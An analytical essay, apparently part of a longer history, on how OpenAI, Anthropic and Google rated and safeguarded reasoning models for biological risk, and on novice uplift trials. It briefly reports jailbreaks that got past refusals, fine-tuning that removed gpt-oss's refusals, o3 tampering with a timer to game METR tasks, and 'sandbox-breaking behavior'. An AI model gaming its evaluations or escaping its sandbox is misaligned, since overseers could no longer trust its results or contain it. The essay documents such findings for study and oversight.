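Reasoning can also make a model safer. OpenAI trained the o-series with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason explicitly through written safety rules before it answers. A model that works out which rule applies is more likely than one that only matches patterns to answer a harmless question about "killing" a computer program and to refuse a dangerous request disguised in an unfamiliar way.

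The improvement was large in OpenAI's own testing. On a set of difficult harmful requests, GPT-4o gave a safe response 71% of the time and o1-preview 93%. StrongReject, an academic test, measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Against the most effective tenth of its jailbreaks for each request, GPT-4o had a safety score of 0.22, o1-preview 0.84, and its successor, the full o1, 0.72.

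All of this is relevant only to the post-mitigation rating. If someone steals the model and removes its refusals, its skill in applying OpenAI's rules no longer matters, but its skill in planning an experiment remains. That reasoning models refuse better is therefore a reason to think a model with its safeguards in place is safe to release, but not a reason to rate its underlying ability any lower.

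OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini the same category ratings before and after safeguards, "to err on the side of caution", although the models' better refusals might have been used to justify lower ratings after safeguards. The results support that choice. Safety-trained models reliably refused the long questions on biological attacks, but they answered the laboratory quizzes almost as well as the versions without safety training. On ProtocolQA, o1-preview scored 74.5% without safety training and 73.1% with it. An attacker who asks only laboratory questions, such as why an experiment failed, may never be refused. But most people who ask such questions are scientists, and a model that refused them all would be useless in a laboratory.

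Jailbreaks also still worked. OpenAI found that when a testing firm used automated methods to rephrase requests the models had refused, o1-preview still refused 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. In a public contest before the release of the full o1, about 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of it succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. After reviewing the conversations, OpenAI concluded that o1's rate was higher because it gave longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals.

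## OpenAI redraws its levels and labs raise biological ratings as a precaution (April to August 2025)

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI abolished the Medium rating, which it had given to every reasoning model it had rated. Within four months, OpenAI and Anthropic were protecting their strongest models as if those models could help a novice make a biological weapon, although neither company said it had shown that they could.

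| Date (2025) | Model | Decision on biology |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | Below High |
| 22 May | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution |
| 17 July | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, as a precaution |
| 1 August | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Early warning for a CBRN threshold |
| 5 August | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Below High, even after harmful fine-tuning |
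| 7 August | OpenAI's GPT-5 (its reasoning model) | High, as a precaution |

### Two levels and three categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only two risk levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, and its guidelines called for halting further development of a Critical model until it had.

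OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work, but those levels had let outsiders follow the trend. The new scale would have put both GPT-4o and deep research "below High", hiding the rise between them.

In biology and chemistry, a model is now High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI measures the help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the baseline included newer chatbots, each stronger release would make it easier for later models to stay below High. Anthropic had tried to avoid the same problem in 2023 by leaving other language models out of its baseline.

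A model is Critical if it "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's example is a new biological agent comparable to those in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, which combine high mortality with easy transmission. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

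The 2023 version rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. Under the new wording, a model that helps an expert make a novel but only moderately dangerous agent meets neither definition. OpenAI still doesn't quantify "meaningful" or say what share of novices a model would have to enable. The definition might cover a model that helps only one exceptionally gifted novice in 10,000, or it might require a model to help most novices.

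The framework tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must meet five criteria: there is a plausible path from the model to the harm, the ability can be measured, the harm would be severe, people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI split its old autonomy category, keeping self-improvement and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, partly because it can't fully study them outside classified settings.

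Reasoning models also changed how often OpenAI needed to test. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It now tests every frontier model it plans to release, along with any other new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold. It runs automated tests first, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies.

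Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Under the new text, fine-tuned versions of a model rated below High ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think their abilities have risen significantly.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The new framework also allows OpenAI to change its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

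Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure rather than safety governed the company's decisions.

OpenAI's conditions address part of this criticism. The clause changes the safeguards a rating requires, not the rating itself, so OpenAI couldn't use a rival's release to declare its own model less capable. But OpenAI could easily stay more protective than a rival that has no safeguards. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the world gets more dangerous, because another poorly protected model adds less to a risk that is already high. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could gradually weaken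 its safeguards in response to the others while remaining slightly stricter than the last one to do so.

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously promised to release nothing above Medium. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 rule already let OpenAI release a High model if safeguards brought its rating down to Medium. OpenAI now leaves the rating at High and decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so its system cards no longer give a second rating after safeguards.

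### The case for and against dropping persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it thought the risks didn't fit the definition of severe harm and many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It planned to address them by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating covert influence operations.

Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that makes tools against AI-manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to some people, such as children or people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading a risk just as their models approached it. An anonymous AI safety researcher from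 outside OpenAI defended the decision. He considered persuasion hard to test before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and he thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle it.

The argument that society should deal with persuasion is strongest for mild forms of it. In 2023 OpenAI described the Critical level as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Terms of service and labels on AI-made content would do little against such a model. OpenAI promised to keep studying persuasion, but without a threshold it is not obliged to act on what it finds.

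Much better evidence came in June 2026 from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

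In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI system asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write in a short time. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted success better than how many of them were accurate. Models without reasoning can also write quickly and at length, so these results provide little evidence about whether reasoning makes a model more persuasive.

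The study weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to test, since the researchers measured it with paid participants and a chat window. It also suggests that AI offers something new, because skilled persuasion used to take a skilled person's time. But among people the researchers contacted again after five to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. A two-point shift in opinion falls far short of the severe and irreversible harm that OpenAI's criteria require, so OpenAI had a defensible reason for removing persuasion from a framework about mass casualties. The critics' stronger point is that no other binding threshold replaced it.

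### Why o3 and o4-mini stayed below High

OpenAI (2025) first used the new framework in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that could also browse the web and run code. It rated both below High in all three categories, though the decision on biology was close.

| Biology test | Experts' scores | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Median 42%, consensus 54% | All below the consensus; one version of o3 beat the median |
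| Gryphon tacit knowledge | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | Average 40% | Above average, as GPT-4o already was |

The written ProtocolQA had been the best evidence against rating o1 High, but it was much weaker evidence against rating o3 High. A version of o3 with web access and no refusals beat the median, and of the versions tested, it was the closest to what a determined attacker would want. Some of the gain may have come from online discussion of the questions, since the test adapts a published one. OpenAI also reported that its long questions about biological attacks were becoming less useful as a test, because the versions without refusals could now put together relevant information on all five stages.

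OpenAI concluded that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, almost the same finding as for o1-preview. It was much less reassuring about novices than before, writing that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" and that it expected to cross the threshold soon. It still had not published a trial in which novices used the models. The evidence for keeping o3 below High was that the model had not matched the consensus of several experts, a far more demanding standard than being useful to a novice.

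Although the rating didn't require it, OpenAI added a separate reasoning model that monitored answers about biology and could block them. In OpenAI's test, the monitor missed four of 309 unsafe conversations, which testers had produced in about 1,000 hours. The test did not include attackers who changed their approach after being blocked.

The evidence was stronger in cybersecurity, where a High rating means a model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. With 12 attempts per challenge, o3 solved 89% of the high-school hacking challenges, 68% at university level and 59% at professional level. OpenAI considered the professional result insufficient for High but didn't publish a pass mark. For a more useful test, it built two small simulated networks, one of them deliberately easier than a real intrusion.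 Neither model could break through either network, alone or with hints. They succeeded only when OpenAI gave them code containing part of the solution. Failing a task easier than the real one, even with hints, is good evidence against a High rating. An outside firm, Pattern Labs, likewise found that o3 solved none of its four hard challenges and would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

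OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. On a test of reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, o3 scored 44%, up from zero for o3-mini. On a harder test, rebuilding published AI research from scratch, o3 scored 18% and o4-mini 24%, about the same as o1. METR found that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. It also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts, for example by tampering with the timer that measured its program's speed. METR did not think o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that testing a model only after training gives limited assurance.

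### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons-planning trial

Five weeks later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. The relevant threshold covered "the ability to significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, making or using CBRN weapons, which is close to OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

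The most direct evidence came from a trial run by Anthropic. It put contracted participants into groups of eight to 10 and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards, along with its extended thinking and research tools. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

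On average, the internet group scored 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released alongside Opus 4) scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

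That caution was justified because a small change in scores would have changed the result. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. In a group that size, one participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have been enough to make that difference. With the internet group at 25%, the trial also could not have reached the upper cut-off of five, which signalled significant danger, because even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only four.

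Every participant also made at least one critical mistake. Anthropic called such trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world, where an attacker needs materials, persistence and practical skill as well as a written plan. It still kept a similar cut-off to be conservative.

Other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and a score above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and far short of the 27 that would have caused alarm. In another test, no model designed DNA fragments that could both assemble into a virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk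 at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Sonnet 4 stayed under the older ASL-2 safeguards, although its scores of 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks also fell in the uncertain range. Anthropic based this decision on Sonnet 4's overall results, which had improved only modestly. Both models could reason at length before answering, so that ability alone didn't determine which safeguards they received.

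The results were also only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had resolved to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not it had established that they were needed, because it wanted to practise using them before they became necessary.

### What ASL-3 added

The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers. These were separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's responses and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat the protections for one question after another. An attacker would need that kind of access because building a weapon takes many steps over a long time. Anthropic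 was not trying to stop people from learning a single widely available fact, such as the formula for sarin.

Slower systems looked for breaches afterwards. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and planned to fix jailbreaks within days or weeks of finding them. It could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking so that legitimate research could continue.

Classifiers can't stop someone who has stolen the weights, so ASL-3 also required protection against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. In its announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would have to copy them slowly or create unusual traffic that the company could detect and block.

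### OpenAI and Google in July and August

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with the ability to operate websites and software on a virtual computer. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, the company's first High rating in any category. It called this a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, OpenAI had faced the same kind of uncertainty about o3 and had rated it below High.

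On 1 August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Google reported that the model had reached the early warning for the company's lower CBRN threshold, which concerns help for people with few resources. Google did not conclude that the model had reached the threshold itself.

GPT-5 followed on 7 August. It directs each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, on the same precautionary grounds as the agent. Under OpenAI's framework, each High rating required strong safeguards against misuse before release and stronger security for the model's weights.

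### Acting on "cannot rule out"

These decisions reversed the burden of proof. Critics of o1-preview's rating had complained that OpenAI released the model without showing that its risk was below High. Under Anthropic's policy, a model needs the stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that it is "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so a model with inconclusive test results needs them too.

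Let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, *L* the harm that extra safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of those safeguards. A company that weighs costs against expected harm should add the safeguards when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If, for illustration, *L* were 50 times *C*, the company should add them at any probability above 2%, even though a model just above that line would almost certainly not have reached the threshold.

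If the company rates a model too high, classifiers mistakenly block legitimate answers to scientists, every conversation takes more computing, and engineers spend time on unnecessary protections. These problems are reversible, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. If the company rates a model too low, an attacker may get help that can't be taken back. Waiting for certainty also has a drawback, because Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to the threshold.

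The argument is sound for a model that the company keeps on its own servers, where the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm of a pandemic. It supports adding safeguards but doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. A precautionary High rating means the company considered *p* too large to ignore. None of the companies published an estimate of *p*, so outsiders can't tell whether they thought the danger likely or remote.

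### Objections to the precautionary ratings

Raising a model's rating as a precaution can also let weak tests persist, because the company gets credit for responsibility and has less reason to find out what its model can do. By 2025 the tests were weak. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had quickly come to score close to the maximum on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests for biological risk, so the tests could no longer distinguish between them. Of the seven companies compared in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), published that July, only Anthropic reported a human uplift trial.

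Weak tests are a good reason to add safeguards, because the alternative is to release the model without them on the same poor evidence. The objection gets stronger if the uncertainty becomes permanent. Anthropic was at least co-sponsoring a larger trial to get better evidence, in which novices would do real laboratory work.

Others thought the companies were exaggerating the danger, and could point out that nobody had yet shown that a language model helped a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) disclosed a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference. It also cited a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models.

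Anthropic replied that models had improved a great deal since 2023 and that its planning trial now showed clearer warning signs. It described a biological attack with AI help as unlikely but potentially very severe, and acknowledged an internal debate about the size of the risk. It was also worried that even the internet group did surprisingly well in the pilot, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. If beginners can manage laboratory work without AI, a model that supplies the missing knowledge is more dangerous, but some of those beginners may not need the model. The pilot involved only eight people and simple procedures, so it can't settle the matter. The sceptics were right that Anthropic had not demonstrated the danger, as Anthropic accepted, but a precautionary rating doesn't require such a demonstration.

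Anthropic's critics also accused it of changing an inconvenient promise. In 2023 it had committed to defining ASL-4, including detailed warning tests, before training any ASL-3 model. When it released Opus 4, its policy described the abilities that would require the next set of safeguards but didn't include those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date, that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that the board approves changes in consultation with a trust set up to hold the company to account.

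Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, and it had published the revision. But the missing tests mattered, because releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 required Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-4. It relied partly on questions about unusual genetic engineering, which had no clear pass mark and which it called only a weak signal. Models scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. Stronger evidence came from a specialist, who thought Opus 4 was unlikely to give experts much help with novel weapons. Anthropic judged the model still far from ASL-4. That was probably correct, but the 2023 promise would have required Anthropic to say in advance what result would have changed its conclusion.

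### Rating a model whose safeguards users can remove

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Classifiers on OpenAI's servers can't protect such a model, and users can train away its refusals. OpenAI also can't withdraw it if someone later finds a dangerous use. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing models with the access people will have, including fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights.

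OpenAI tested what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for harm. It first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests, so that the model stopped refusing them. It then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Even after this training, gpt-oss-120b did worse in both fields than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below High, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High. OpenAI also found that its biological ability was at most slightly greater than that of open-weight models people could already download.

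This was a far better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. Few terrorists could match OpenAI's computing power or its experience with reinforcement learning, so its attempt was a reasonable estimate of the worst that users could do at the time. But the comparison with o3 provides only a small margin of safety, because in April OpenAI had called its models "on the cusp" of helping novices. Fine-tuning methods will also improve while the weights remain available.

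Taking precautions is harder with an open-weight model. OpenAI could release ChatGPT agent despite its doubts because it could add safeguards and tighten them later. The only comparable precaution for gpt-oss was to keep the weights private, which would have prevented researchers and companies from using them. OpenAI could not recall the weights if its rating proved wrong, so it needed stronger evidence that gpt-oss was below High than it would for a model on its own servers.

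## What trials with people showed about the biological ratings (2025 to November 2026)

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience tried to teach themselves virology techniques in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half of them could use the same models that OpenAI and Anthropic were rating at the time. The companies were raising their biological ratings because they couldn't rule out that a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon, and an experiment with real novices is the most direct way to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results. One of its two senior authors, Luca Righetti, had argued in 2024 that OpenAI's published tests couldn't show whether o1-preview should be rated High.

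### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, for hourly pay.

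The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These included Claude Opus 4 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 after OpenAI released it in August. For the internet group, the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the automatic summaries on search engines. The comparison is therefore close to the one in OpenAI's definition of High, where the baseline is the tools available in 2021.

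Five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a modified adeno-associated virus, a type common in gene therapy that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

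The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

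AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. The best evidence that it helped comes from the cell-growing task. If AI had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 68.8% and 55.3% would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The gap among regular attenders is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone because people choose whether to keep coming. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

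Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring one into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each step. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, all except the last step of assembling DNA.

### Why so few successes leave the question open

Only nine people completed the central tasks. If two more people in the AI group had completed them, that group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling them.

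The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% respectively, which would still have meant about nine successes without AI and 21 with it. The laboratory work turned out to be much harder than almost anyone had expected. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

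Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounted for task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 20% of novices can complete a task with the internet, about 28% would complete it with AI, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned comparison. It is still the best available estimate of how mid-2025 models affected novices' success in a laboratory.

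OpenAI never defined "meaningful" uplift with a number, so it's unclear whether 1.4 qualifies. In its 2025 planning trial, Anthropic treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable, and even the top of Hong's range is below that. But Anthropic was comparing marks for written plans, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

The expected number of successes also depends on how many people try. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of succeeding at a task without AI, a model that multiplies that chance by 1.42 raises the expected number of successes from five to about seven. A model could do more harm by increasing the number of people who try, if its help persuades them to start a project they would otherwise have thought hopeless. Hong's trial couldn't measure this effect because the researchers recruited all the participants, although those with AI did begin more of the tasks.

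In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August report on its models' risks, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that an uplift of 1.42 does not worry him much, since AI will speed up nearly all mental work. He was concerned about speed-ups of 10 times or more, and above all about people becoming able to do things they previously couldn't do at all. A ratio is a poor measure of that last danger because it is undefined if nobody succeeds without AI, however many succeed with it.

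The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect, such as turning beginners into virologists. It doesn't show that the precautionary ratings were a mistake, because the companies had claimed only that they couldn't rule out meaningful help from the models, and the trial, the largest public one of its kind, didn't rule it out either.

### Bigger gains on written tasks

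In the same month, a study of written and computer-based work found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

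The interval in Zhang's study begins almost exactly where Hong's ends, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between their results. However, the two studies measured different things with different participants.

Part of the explanation is that a novice can complete a written task by copying a correct answer from a model without understanding it. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the models supplied most of the ability and that some users made the results worse. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the instructions by hand and keep the cells alive.

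Novices also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. This hurt them most in assembling DNA, where they needed the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend fragments and reagents. According to Hong and colleagues, the models often got these wrong. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. An expert might have spotted the mistakes. This is a serious problem for benchmarks that experts write in technical language, because a model's score on them may reflect its usefulness to experts more than to beginners.

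Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Some laboratory skills are easier to show on video than to describe, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

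Having so much time probably also narrowed the gap. Someone with 39 sessions, unlimited attempts and a search engine can eventually find much of what a model would explain immediately. The AI group succeeded in growing cells six days sooner, which is consistent with this explanation.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper, concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Hong's trial doesn't refute this, because its participants were mostly students who could work on the tasks only during study hours, and a determined attacker would have no such limit. Unlike an attacker, though, they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain dangerous materials, set up the equipment or combine the separate tasks into one project. So even the participants who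 completed the central tasks hadn't shown that they could make a weapon.

People normally learn to grow cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group learned without a teacher or AI, far more than the researchers had expected. Anthropic's small pilot in 2024 had a similarly surprising result. OpenAI's 2024 argument that models can't replace hands-on skill is weaker for any laboratory skill that a beginner can pick up from videos in a few weeks, because that skill is less of a barrier.

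### What changes with newer models

By the time Hong and colleagues published, AI companies had replaced most of the models in the trial. The researchers warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the strongest models could do. They pointed to newer biology systems such as Biomni Lab, which makes far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols.

Better models should help most with the tasks where older models made mistakes. If wrong sequences and reagents held people back in assembling DNA, a model that gets them right could raise the success rate considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, reported that the model led on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including bioinformatics and protein design. Users are also getting better at using AI. But even flawless instructions can't stop a novice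 from accidentally contaminating a dish, and the 2025 results don't show how much of the failure came from bad advice and how much from poor lab technique.

Uplift in the laboratory has probably risen above 1.4, by an unknown amount. Measuring the increase would require another trial with more participants, easier tasks or a longer period, so that enough people succeed to compare the groups. Eight weeks of laboratory work followed by six months of analysis is also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 only 10 weeks after Mythos 5.1.

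### CB-1 and CB-2

In 2026, Anthropic rated its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-1 concerns known weapons, so it largely overlaps with the threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached.

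CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which could be worse than any that exist, and Anthropic has well-resourced teams in mind. A model that greatly sped up such a team's work on a known pathogen would not, for that reason alone, reach either threshold. As Mowshowitz summarises the reasoning, these teams could already make known weapons, so AI would change little for them unless it helped them create something new. He mostly rejects the distinction, because making a weapon much easier to build matters even if the builders could have managed without help.

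With each generation after Opus 4, Anthropic became more confident that its models had CB-1 capabilities. It thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold, because the model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts a lot of time and combined knowledge from different fields. Anthropic tested that model with questioning by experts, automated tests and two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. By September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities.

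This is a stronger claim than a precautionary rating, and it may well be right. But "significantly help" is as vague as OpenAI's "meaningful". In the ordinary sense, a model that saves a student several days of searching helps significantly, and by that standard many models would have reached CB-1 some time ago. If the phrase means that a beginner becomes likely to succeed in a real laboratory, the models of mid-2025 fell far short, since 95% of the people who had them in Hong's trial failed to complete the central tasks.

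### What the CB-1 rating meant in practice

Anthropic now releases its strongest models in two versions. Claude Fable is for everyone and has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 5. In early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said the protection was just as robust. Researchers who need the full model can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

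When a model has a high biological rating, most scientists must either use a less capable assistant in their own field or apply for fuller access. Anthropic seems to be reducing this burden as its classifiers improve.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reported that the biological classifiers had failed to run on contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. Mowshowitz put the number of contractors at roughly 50,000 and explained that their traffic was labelled as internal use. The contractors were paid to give feedback on the models, so the chance that one of them was planning an attack is small, but for 11 months nobody noticed that their traffic lacked the company's main defence against misuse.

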